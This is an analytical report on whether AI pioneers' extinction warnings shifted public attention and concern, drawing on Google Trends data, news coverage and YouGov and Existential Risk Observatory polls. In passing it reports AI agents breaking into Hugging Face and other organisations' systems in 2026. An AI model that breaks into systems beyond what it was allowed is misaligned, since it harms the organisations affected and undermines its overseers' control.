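# Did AI pioneers' warnings change public concern about AI? The evidence from searches, polls and experiments

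## The warnings, and what would count as an effect

In the spring of 2023, several of the scientists whose research underlies modern artificial intelligence (AI) began telling the public that the technology could end humanity. The two best known are Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google that April to talk about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Both have continued to give warnings in interviews, open letters and meetings with politicians. Over the same period, pollsters asked people what they thought of AI, and a few researchers ran experiments in which some participants read a warning and others did not. These polls and experiments make it possible to study how the warnings affected public opinion. In this report, *pioneer warnings* are public statements by Hinton, Bengio and other founders of modern AI that the technology could end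 or gravely harm humanity.

### Who gave the warnings, and why people might listen

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent decades on neural networks, programs built from layers of simple connected units that learn from examples. He began long before they could recognise faces or hold a conversation. By the time he left Google, where he had worked for more than ten years, he had won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). He shared the award with Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024 he also won a Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", as a Senate of Canada committee put it when introducing him as a witness. The committee's introduction also called him the "Godfather of AI", as journalists usually do.

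Most people cannot check a claim that future AI systems will escape human control, but they can see who is making it, and they may sensibly give weight to a person who invented part of the technology. Listeners also tend to trust a speaker more when the message goes against the speaker's own interests, as Hinton's and Bengio's did. Hinton gave up a job to speak, and he told the New York Times that he consoled himself about his past work with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Bengio had changed his mind. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* he attributed his signature to an "unexpected acceleration" and added that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago".

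Still, the prizes were for making networks learn, and it isn't obvious that this standing should carry over to forecasts of what networks will do to society. Hinton seems to agree. McCurry, in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, quotes the Irish premier, Micheál Martin, who said after meeting him in 2026 that Hinton had been clear that "he's a scientist, not a policy expert". LeCun has the same Turing Award and has publicly dismissed the fear of extinction, so deferring to prizewinners gives no clear answer. Other people saw the warnings as a diversion. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies would keep releasing a technology that frightened them, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the talk of monsters drew attention away from data theft, energy use and bias. People who share Bender's view may believe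 a warning less after seeing who signed it.

### The warnings by date

The opinion data can be set against seven moments.

- March 2023, the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio signed, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms. Hinton did not. He later told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he had quit, and in May he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".
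- 1 May 2023, Hinton's exit. The New York Times reported that he had left Google and why. Within days he was telling other outlets that AI was an "existential risk" and that it "might end up being more urgent" than climate change.
- 30 May 2023, the CAIS statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long. It asks the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, which ran to more than 350 names on the first day.
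- October 2023 to December 2024, Hinton's broadcast and Nobel-period remarks. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that AI might one day take over from humanity. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024 he spoke of a longer-term existential threat from digital beings more intelligent than people. Later that month, on BBC Radio 4, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent.
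- 22 October 2025, the statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The Future of Life Institute again organised it, and both Hinton and Bengio signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
- 16 September 2026, the briefing in Congress. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced an hour with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* gives his answer to the question of how long lawmakers had: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."
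- 13 November 2026, the Dublin summit. Hinton addressed the leaders of the European Union at an informal meeting, alongside Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

The dates of the warnings are less precise than they look. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) is dated 22 March, but Mila dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, so a poll from the last week of March can't be clearly placed before or after the letter. The publicity around Hinton's exit lasted weeks. Days after the news broke, he told the Guardian that he was getting a request to talk every two minutes, according to Fortune (2023), and by 8 May he had spoken to the BBC, Reuters, CNN, Wired and an MIT Technology Review conference. The CAIS statement followed three weeks later. A pollster who asked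 a question in April 2023 and again in June could not separate any effect of Hinton's exit from any effect of the statement.

The public heard the pioneers alongside other prominent figures. The Decoder's headline *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* puts its one AI pioneer third, and Daniel refers to the pause letter simply as Elon Musk's. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are listed directly below Hinton and Bengio on the CAIS statement. If opinion moved after 30 May 2023, it was in response to scientists and company chiefs speaking together, and people may have trusted the two groups to very different degrees.

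The content changed as well. The pause letter asked for a halt, the CAIS statement for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, and the 2025 statement for a ban. By late 2026 Hinton was mostly talking about how soon AI might overtake people. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, he explains that he used to say it might happen within ten years, until he heard the researcher Paul Christiano argue that it might take eighteen months, which he found terrifying. He gave his two latest warnings behind closed doors. The public learned of them from what he told reporters and, in the Dublin case, from politicians such as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who spoke afterwards of the "enormous risks" he had described. In September reporters were also still covering a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform where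 developers share models. Hinton called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". A rise in worry that autumn could have come from the break-in or from Hinton's account of it.

### Five things that could change

People who say the warnings "raised concern" may mean any of five things. The table defines each one, using the example of Joan, an invented bus driver who reads about Hinton in May 2023.

| Outcome | Definition | Joan in April 2023 | Joan in June 2023 |
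|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much people search for, read about or hear about a subject in a given period | Has never looked up AI | Has searched for Hinton's name and read two articles about him |
| Awareness | Connecting AI with human extinction, measured by whether people name AI as a likely cause of it | Names nuclear war and climate change | The same |
| Concern | How worried people say they are about an outcome when asked | "Somewhat worried" that AI could end humanity | The same |
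| Stated probability | How likely people say an outcome is, in words or as a percentage | 5 percent | The same |
| Priority | How high people rank an issue against others | Puts AI below hospitals, rents and wages | The same |

Search data would count Joan as affected and every opinion poll would count her as unaffected. Both would be right.

Other combinations are possible. Joan's brother might raise his estimate from 5 percent to 20 percent and still leave AI at the bottom of his list, because he doubts that any government can do much about it or because he has more urgent problems, such as paying his rent. Someone else might think extinction very unlikely and still worry about it a great deal, as nervous fliers do about crashes. And because priority is a ranking, AI can move down the list while worry about it grows, if worry about something else grows faster.

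Attention differs from the other four because it is an activity rather than a state of mind. People stop searching for a subject once they have learned what they wanted to know, so a collapse in searches a month after a warning is weak evidence of whether the searchers still believe what they read.

The distinctions also matter because the warnings had different aims. Read literally, the CAIS statement is a claim about priority, while Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is a probability. The Center for AI Safety said its statement had a more modest aim, to "open up discussion" and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It could achieve that even if poll results didn't change.

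### The claim in four premises

"The pioneers' warnings changed public concern about AI" is a compressed argument. Unpacked, it needs four premises.

1. People noticed the warnings. Search volumes and counts of news stories bear on this, and so do survey questions that ask whether respondents have heard of them.
2. Their beliefs about extinction then moved. Only a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after can show it, whether the question measures awareness, concern or stated probability.
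3. The warnings caused the move. Timing is weak evidence here, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and either could have produced the same rise. Experiments that show a warning to some people and withhold it from others are stronger evidence, though of something slightly different.
4. The move lasted. This takes the same question again, months and preferably years later.

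The experiments address a slightly different question, because participants read the whole message with nothing else on the screen. Outside the experiments, most people may have missed the warnings or seen only a headline among others. A good experiment can show that a warning is able to change minds, but whether the warnings of 2023 did so also depends on how many people they reached. The experimental evidence is therefore useful only to the extent that there is also evidence that people noticed the warnings.

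Flat poll results weaken the claim that the warnings had an effect, but they don't disprove it. Concern might have fallen as people got used to chatbots if the warnings hadn't held it up. Polls can't rule this out, because they can't measure what concern would have been in 2023 if Hinton had stayed at Google. But it would be a mistake to rely on this possibility, because anyone who counts both a rise and a flat line as proof of an effect is no longer testing the claim.

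The warnings might also have worked indirectly. A senator who had heard of Hinton may have influenced voters who hadn't. Such an effect would appear late and gradually, which before-and-after polls are bad at detecting.

### How to read the surveys and experiments

A poll questions a sample and infers what the whole population thinks. The margin of error says how far the sample's answer is likely to lie from the population's through the luck of the draw alone. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is

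$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A poll of 1,000 people with an even split has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many such samples, roughly 95 in 100 would land within 3 points of the truth. The margin on the difference between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, because both have sampling error. A rise from 50 to 53 percent after a warning might be real, but two polls of that size cannot show that it is. When the shares are near 10 percent, the margin on the difference drops to about 2.6 points.

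The formula assumes that everybody in the population had a known chance of selection. Many AI polls break this assumption because they use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the pollster does not weight on. People who fill in online surveys for small payments may well know more about AI than the rest of the population, and the margin of error does not account for that. Such bias matters less when the poll is used to measure change. If a panel overstates worry by five points in both April and June, the difference between the two months is still correct.

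Most of the trend data come from repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. This design can show change in the population as a whole but not in individuals. If one person in ten became more worried after Hinton left Google and another one in ten became less worried, the polls before and after would look the same. Detecting those shifts requires surveying the same people again, which costs more and is done less often.

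Wording can affect a poll's results as much as sampling. An unprompted question, such as "What, if anything, might wipe out humanity?", doesn't mention AI. A prompted question names AI or lists it as an option. Prompted questions generally produce far higher figures, partly because people are reminded of AI and partly because respondents with no view will usually choose an answer anyway. Because the two kinds of question measure different things, a low unprompted figure one year and a high prompted figure the next are not evidence that concern rose.

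Experiments deal with rival causes by assigning participants at random. The researcher in effect tosses a coin to decide whether each participant reads the warning or reads something neutral or nothing at all. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, anxiety and familiarity with ChatGPT, and also in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is the treatment effect, the difference that the message made. Experiments have a margin of error too, so one with 1,000 people in each group will often fail to detect an effect of 3 points.

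Even in a randomised experiment, participants who have just read about extinction and are then asked about it can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect, and it can be mistaken for persuasion. Most experiments also ask their questions within minutes of the message, so they don't show whether the effect would last a week. And if everyone in the treated group reads a warning with Hinton's name on it, the result cannot separate the influence of the name from that of the argument. To isolate the endorsement effect, the part of a message's influence that comes from who supports it, the researcher has to keep the text fixed and randomise the name.

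## Attention: web searches and news coverage

Search data have an advantage over polls as evidence that people noticed the warnings, because people search when they want to know something and don't have to remember it later or admit it to an interviewer. The data also cover every day of 2023, including the days after Hinton left Google. But they are easy to misread, and some published claims about public interest in AI risk depend on misreading them.

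### What Google Trends reports

Nearly all the search data come from Google Trends, a free tool that charts interest in a search term over time. It doesn't give the number of searches. As Google explains in its guide to the data, the company takes a sample of searches, divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. If $n_t$ is the number of sampled searches for the term in week $t$ and $N_t$ is the number of sampled searches for anything, the chart shows

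$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{n_t/N_t}{\max_u\,(n_u/N_u)}$$

where the maximum is taken over every week in the window that the user has chosen. A value of 100 therefore marks the busiest week in the window, whether a thousand people searched or ten million. In a training exercise for journalists, the Google News Initiative has readers change the dates and then add a second topic, the ketogenic diet, so that they can see the maximum move.

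One very busy week can flatten everything else on the chart. The table uses invented numbers.

| Week | Searches for the term, per million searches | Chart of weeks 1 to 4 | Chart of weeks 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 2 |
| 5 | 200 | not included | 100 |

Interest doubled in week 4. A chart made that week would have shown a dramatic jump, but one made a week later would have shown a flat line. The line would also look flat if the 200 belonged to a different term on the same chart.

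The line can also rise when the number of searches falls. Suppose people in a country make 1 billion searches in an ordinary week, 2,000 of them for "AI risk". In a holiday week they make 800 million, 1,800 of them for "AI risk". The count has fallen by 10 percent, but the share has risen from 2 per million to 2.25, so the line goes up.

Google shows low-volume terms as 0 and adds random noise to protect privacy, and it warns that an isolated spike in a low-volume term may be only noise. It also says that some automated searches get through its filters. Comparisons between 2023 and 2026 need extra care because many people now ask chatbots their questions, and those questions may not appear in the data. Google Trends also leaves out the searches that Google's own AI Mode makes in the background.

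### Measuring a spike

Three numbers describe a spike reasonably well. The baseline, *B*, is the usual level beforehand, for example the median of the previous four weeks. The peak, *P*, is the highest point after the event. The third number is how many days pass after the peak before half the rise has gone, which happens when the line falls to

$$B + \frac{P-B}{2}$$

and stays there. With a baseline of 4 and a peak of 100, the halfway level is 52. If the daily readings from the peak onward are 100, 85, 66, 50 and 41, half the rise has gone after three days.

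The fading time is the most robust of the three measures. Google divides every point on a chart by the same number, so adding another search term changes the heights but not the timing, apart from rounding. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of peak to baseline either, but that ratio is meaningless if the baseline is so low that Google shows it as 0.

Overlapping events make all three unreliable. If people were still searching in late May because Hinton had left Google, the baseline for the CAIS statement was too high and the statement's measured effect would be too small.

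### Searches after the warnings of 2023

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest published evidence on searches. It charts worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, which the paper attributes to the CAIS statement, a warning signed by Hinton and Bengio. This is decent evidence that the warning prompted people to search, because the phrase is specific, the timing fits, and no other event that week explains the peak as obviously. But the paper also describes interest as starting from "a very low base", so even a sharp peak could involve few people.

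The interest didn't last. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that it had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". An analysis posted on a discussion forum around the end of that year found that searches about existential risk from AI had fallen back towards their earlier level. Most of the attention had therefore gone within about six months, and possibly within days. The four-year chart isn't detailed enough to show the timing more precisely, because Google plots a window of that length by the week, and Trippenbach and colleagues give no figures for the baseline, the peak or the rate of decline.

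No published series isolates the effect of Hinton's exit from Google. The "AI extinction" chart is a poor substitute, since somebody who had just heard that a famous scientist had left Google would more likely have searched for his name. A researcher could easily produce a better chart by plotting daily searches for "Geoffrey Hinton" from early April to 29 May 2023 beside searches for a common term whose volume barely changes, such as a type of food. Google recommends this kind of comparison for judging scale. The same exercise would be less useful for October 2024, when many people must have looked him up because he had won the Nobel Prize.

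Searches for "AI" were climbing throughout this period. One account from June 2023 puts them at 17 million in January and 42 million in May, and attributes the largest increases to the release of the chatbots ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard. The account credits all its data to Google Trends, which doesn't supply counts, so the millions must have come from somewhere else. Its explanation is plausible for the winter but less convincing for May, because Google opened Bard to most of the world in the same month that Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, tens of millions of searches a month were about AI, and only a small fraction of them can have been about extinction.

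This background growth makes any rise in searches about AI risk ambiguous. If twice as many people are reading about AI, twice as many may look up its dangers without having heard Hinton's warnings. Researchers could adjust for this by dividing searches for "AI extinction" by searches for "AI" and checking whether the ratio rises after a warning. The late-May peak would probably still appear, since no one has reported a collapse in searches for "AI" in June, but the slow rise in "AI extinction" searches over four years might disappear.

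The forum analysis from the end of 2023 also bears on Emily Bender's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Its author estimated how searches on other subjects moved with searches about existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation (a unit based on how much each series normally varies) in existential-risk searches went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright". It also went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and of 0.4 in searches for Bender. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates are reliable only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, which the author concedes is probably false, and "copyright" covers much besides AI. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that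 the warnings crowded out searches about other harms.

### A claim that the warnings raised little interest

Trippenbach and colleagues interpret their charts much more pessimistically. They write that there is "little strong evidence" that the CAIS statement and similar warnings increased public interest in AI regulation. Based partly on their own message tests, they argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

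They support that sentence with the chart of searches for "AI extinction", which is the wrong chart because it doesn't measure interest in regulation. They describe it as showing growing interest and a peak when the CAIS statement came out, so as evidence about attention it suggests the opposite. Another of their charts includes "AI regulation", and they report that searches for it stayed near zero until August 2025. Searches rose then because of news about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

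That second chart is more relevant, but it has the flattening problem because it also plots "AI suicide", which surged in August 2025. Like the 200 in the table above, a surge that large can make every less-searched term look close to zero. Searches for "AI regulation" may have doubled in June 2023 without the chart showing it. Plotting that term alone would show whether they did, as far as the noise in data on rare terms allows.

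The comparison between suicide and extinction is sounder, because the two terms share a scale. News of chatbot-related suicides seems to have prompted far more Google searches than the CAIS statement did. The peaks in "AI suicide" line up with coverage of three deaths, in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. The smaller rise in "AI extinction" that month is probably a by-product of the same news, as Trippenbach and colleagues conclude. They also acknowledge that search data are volatile and a limited guide to how much the public cares. Their charts support the claim that the 2023 warnings caused a brief rise in a kind of search that few people make, but not the broader claim in their text. Nobody has shown that the warnings caused a rise in searches about regulation.

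### A rise that nobody could explain

In 2025 a user of another forum asked why searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" had jumped on 5 June, stayed high for eight weeks, and then dropped back on 2 August to their earlier path of steady growth. Nobody had a convincing answer. One reply suggested a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems, but the Commission announced it on 6 June, a day after the rise began. The same reply conceded that a six-week consultation didn't fit the end date either, and it seems unlikely that a call for comments on EU rules drew in so many ordinary searchers.

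Another forum user, probably looking at the same rise, thought that interest in AI risk had reached a record and attributed about 70 percent of the peak to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in early July. The incident may well have added to the searches, but they had already been high for a month.

Interest in a news story normally jumps, then falls quickly at first and more slowly later. This rise was a plateau that started and ended abruptly, which looks more like automated searches or a change in how Google sampled or sorted its data. This is a guess, and nobody outside Google can check it. Trippenbach and colleagues' account of "AI extinction" searches mentions no such plateau in those weeks, which is mild evidence that the cause had little to do with fear of extinction.

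If Hinton had given a major speech on 4 June 2025, the chart would have looked like strong evidence that he had held the public's attention for two months. The peak in late May 2023 is less likely to be misread in this way, because the search term closely matched the content of the statement.

### September 2026

The largest reported rise in searches followed a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who is not an AI pioneer. In early September 2026, as he was leaving the AI company Anthropic, he warned about the danger from AI in the Wall Street Journal and on CNN. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* (2026). Searches for "what do you need to survive" rose by 1,026 percent, and searches for water purification tablets and how to make stone tools rose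 by more than 500 percent.

The 5,000 percent figure is less informative than it looks. It means that the searches' share of all searches grew at least 51-fold, but a tiny share can grow that much and still be small. Google Trends uses the label "Breakout" for queries that have grown by more than 5,000 percent, often because hardly anyone searched for them before, and the newspaper's figure may be that label written as a number. Comparing whole months also can't separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of other AI news in September, including Hinton's briefing in Congress on the 16th. The survival searches are even weaker evidence. A historian who works with Nibble, the learning app that analysed the trend, suggested that people may find older and simpler ways of life comforting when technology changes fast.

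Reporters found other signs that the subject had spread. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) describes two parents who approached a New Jersey congressman at his daughter's hockey match to ask what was going on, and a minister in Miami whose congregation raised AI at Bible study. The chief executive of a company that sells compliance software said that about half his customers had mentioned their anxieties that week. These are anecdotes, and a reporter looking for worried people will find some. A more telling remark came from Nate Soares, who has argued for years that AI could cause extinction. He said that the message "never broke containment until now". Soares had good reason to notice if the warnings of 2023 had reached people far outside his own circle, though a campaigner may underrate earlier surges of attention during a new one.

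No published search figures separate Hinton's warnings of autumn 2026 from the rest of the news. On the available evidence, Coxon, a departing employee whom few people had heard of, attracted more searches than two Turing Award winners. He may have been more persuasive, or he may have benefited from timing, since he spoke weeks after reports that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### News coverage

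Most people who heard the warnings probably did so through the news, without searching the web. Article counts are therefore a useful second measure, although they show what news outlets published rather than what people read.

On 8 June 2023, nine days after the CAIS statement, a search of Nexis, a database of newspaper articles, found more than 2,000 pieces about AI that used the phrase "existential risk", according to a University of Nottingham blog post. The press was clearly using the phrase by then, but a single total can't show when that began or who introduced it. Many newspapers that day also reported a remark by an adviser to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

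*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with those from the six months after it, 5,846 in all, and finds that coverage became "more cautious and even alarmist". The later period runs to the end of May 2023 and so includes reports on the pause letter and on Hinton's exit, which means some of the alarm may have come from Hinton rather than from ChatGPT's launch. The paper acknowledges that its method can't establish causes. It also notes that coverage of AI grew so much after November 2022 that almost any subject connected with AI would have received more space, which affects every count of this kind.

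Swedish commentators had started writing more about AI before the pioneers' 2023 warnings. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish opinion articles about AI by whether they argued that it posed a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. The number of articles began to climb in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks more modestly, but the majority made no central argument about risk. The sample is too small, with only 32 articles in the no-risk group, to show whether the CAIS statement produced an increase.

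Extinction is also only one of the AI risks that the news covers. In an analysis of news outlets in 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and just ahead of environmental ones. The ranking depends on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) combines socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category, which ranks first. The mix of coverage also varies considerably by country, so readers in some countries may have seen the extinction warnings far more often than readers in others. Neither analysis shows whether the share of coverage devoted to extinction rose after May 2023.

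Article counts also don't capture tone, since an article that mocks Hinton adds as much to the total as one that defends him. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) addresses this with an index of "AI anxiety" in European and American newspaper headlines, based on how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. A daily version for April to June 2023 that separated articles quoting Hinton or Bengio from the rest would show how much of the alarm in the press came from the two men.

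## Awareness: naming AI as a cause of human extinction

Two organisations have polled people about possible causes of human extinction often enough to show whether awareness changed. YouGov, a polling company, lets people pick up to three causes from a list. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks people to write down three causes without showing them a list.

### YouGov's list

YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016) reported the first British results the day after a presidential debate in which Trump ranked nuclear weapons above global warming as a threat. YouGov repeated the question in January 2022, again just after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in mid-2023. It asked Americans in August 2025. The table shows the percentage who chose each of five causes. The full list also includes volcanoes, solar flares, the death of the bees and an alien invasion.

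| Cause | Britain, 2016 | Britain, January 2022 | Britain, after the invasion of Ukraine | Britain, mid-2023 | US, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38 | 43 | 61 | 55 | 55 |
| Climate change | 31 | 42 | 41 | 38 | 34 |
| A pandemic | 27 | 30 | little change | 29 | 26 |
| A meteor or asteroid | 26 | 25 | little change | 20 | 22 |
| Robots or AI | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 16 |

The share of Britons naming AI as a cause of human extinction barely changed in six years and then rose by 10 points in 15 months. No other cause's share rose over those months, according to YouGov (2023). Sampling error can't explain the rise. YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022) covers 1,747 adults, and if the 2023 poll had at least 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is under 3 points.

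The 2023 poll was very well timed to pick up an effect of the pioneers' warnings. YouGov's article dates the prime minister's response to the CAIS statement to "last week", so people probably answered within days of the statement, when searches for "AI extinction" were near their peak. But the previous poll was in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 10-point rise therefore covers ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's exit and the CAIS statement, and the polls can't be used to separate their effects. The warnings could have added roughly 10 points at most by then, unless something else was pushing the figure down.

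More Britons saw AI as a likely cause of human extinction, but they didn't think extinction was any closer. The share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime was 9 percent in January 2022 and between 9 and 11 percent in mid-2023. The warnings may have changed people's idea of how the world might end without frightening them, but answers to the lifetime question don't seem to change easily. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which came between the two polls, didn't noticeably change them either, although the share choosing nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose by 12 points.

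Support for preparing against AI rose more than awareness did. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 43 percent in January 2022, which YouGov called the biggest single change over that period. The warnings can't explain those 16 points because they came long after the rise began. Support then grew faster, from about 3 points a year to 20 points in 15 months, and reached 64 percent in mid-2023.

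Contingency plans are easy to support, because the question doesn't mention what they would cost or what the government would give up to make them. In January 2022, 72 percent of Britons wanted a plan for the bees dying out, and 15 percent wanted one for an alien invasion. The comparison with other threats is therefore more informative than the 64 percent. Between January 2022 and mid-2023, support for planning rose by 21 points for AI, and by between 1 and 9 points for asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Even after that rise, AI had only caught up with asteroids and volcanoes, and was still about 20 points behind the other three.

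### How large a rise of 10 points is

For comparison, 43 percent of Britons chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction in late January 2022. Just after the invasion of Ukraine, YouGov found that 61 percent did, a rise of 18 points in little more than a month.

The share of Britons choosing AI rose just over half as much as the share choosing nuclear war, and that rise was measured over 15 months. The gap is even wider as a proportion of the people who could have changed their answer. Before the invasion, 57 percent of Britons had not chosen nuclear war, and a net 18 percent of Britons then switched to it, nearly a third of those who could have. In early 2022, 93 percent had not chosen AI, and a net 10 percent of Britons had switched to it by mid-2023, about one in nine of those who could have. AI's share did more than double, from 7 to 17 percent, while nuclear war's grew by two-fifths,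 from 43 to 61 percent, but a share that starts small can double with a gain of only a few points.

Other comparisons make the warnings look more effective. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the share of Britons who chose a pandemic rose only from 27 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in January 2022, which is within the margin of error. Perhaps living through a pandemic persuaded people that humanity survives them. Climate change gained 11 points over the same period, about as much as AI later gained, but took more than five years to do so. AI's rise was therefore smaller than the effect of a nuclear-armed state starting a war in Europe, but fast compared with any other change in the series.

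The nuclear figures also show that such a shift can last. By mid-2023, the share naming nuclear war had kept 12 of the 18 points it gained, and it later rose again. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article by London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that two-thirds of Britons chose it in a January 2025 YouGov poll. But the fighting in Ukraine continued through all these polls and kept the subject in the news, whereas a warning is a single day's event unless somebody repeats it.

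The American poll is the best evidence on whether people kept naming AI as a cause. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 percent of the 1,128 adult citizens interviewed from 14 to 16 August 2025 chose robots or AI, with a margin of error of about 3 points after allowing for weighting. More than two years after the CAIS statement, Americans chose AI about as often as Britons had in the days around it. If the two publics are similar, awareness on this measure changed little in between. They do give similar answers about the other causes, including an identical 55 percent for nuclear war, but comparing two countries is still a weak substitute for polling the same country twice.

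### The Observatory's open question

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers in any answer. "Technology" alone doesn't count. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives all five survey results ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The participants come from Prolific, an opt-in panel, but the margins of error in the table come from the formula for a random sample.

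| Date | Share naming AI | People asked | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | about 350 | ±2.7 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 350 | ±3.4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 300 | ±4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 300 | ±4.8 points |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 300 | ±5.4 points |

The Existential Risk Observatory now gives the sample size as 300, but its original report on the first two readings describes seven surveys of 50 people each in April 2023, or 350 in total. The December 2022 sample was probably 350 too, because the report gives that round's share as about 6.9 percent, which fits 24 people out of 350 and no whole number out of 300. In both rounds the Observatory was testing how people react to news items about AI, and these readings come from the answers they gave before seeing the items. The report also says that awareness grew by 178 percent between the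 two rounds, but the rise from 6.9 to 12.3 percent is an increase of 78 percent.

The margin on the difference between the last two readings is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times 0.76}{300}+\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{300}}\approx 0.072$$

or 7.2 points. The measured rise was 10 points, so it clears the margin, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys. The true rise could still be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. By the same test, the rises from 7 to 12 percent and from 15 to 24 percent are also larger than chance would readily produce, though the first only just.

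The exception is the rise from 12 percent in April 2023 to 15 percent in April 2024, the change that matters most for the warnings of 2023. Between those two readings, Hinton left Google, the CAIS statement was published, and Hinton was interviewed on *60 Minutes*. Before rounding, awareness rose by less than 3 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the result is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 8 points.

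Awareness rose most slowly in the year after April 2023. It grew by about 1.4 points a month before then, by 0.2 a month during that year, by 0.45 a month from then until December 2025, and by roughly 1 a month in 2026. If the warnings of May 2023 had produced a lasting jump in awareness, the year after April 2023 should have been one of the fastest periods.

Even the steepening reported in the Observatory's headline is uncertain. A straight line from the first reading to the last passes within the margin of error of all three readings in between, though only just for December 2025. The Observatory says it has too few readings to be sure.

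Two things could hide an effect of the warnings. Awareness may have jumped in June 2023 and faded before the next April, which a yearly survey would miss. YouGov may have recorded its 17 percent in Britain at the peak of such a jump. The April 2023 survey is also an imperfect baseline because the first warnings came before it. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, and one of the news items the Observatory tested that month was a Fox News article about the AI "godfather" and the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. Those first warnings could explain some of the early rise from 7 to 12 percent.

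The Observatory attributes the early rise to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80 percent of participants in each April 2023 survey had heard of. It tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. If Britain followed a similar path in early 2023, much of the 10-point rise in YouGov's polling also happened before Hinton left Google.

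### A campaign group as pollster

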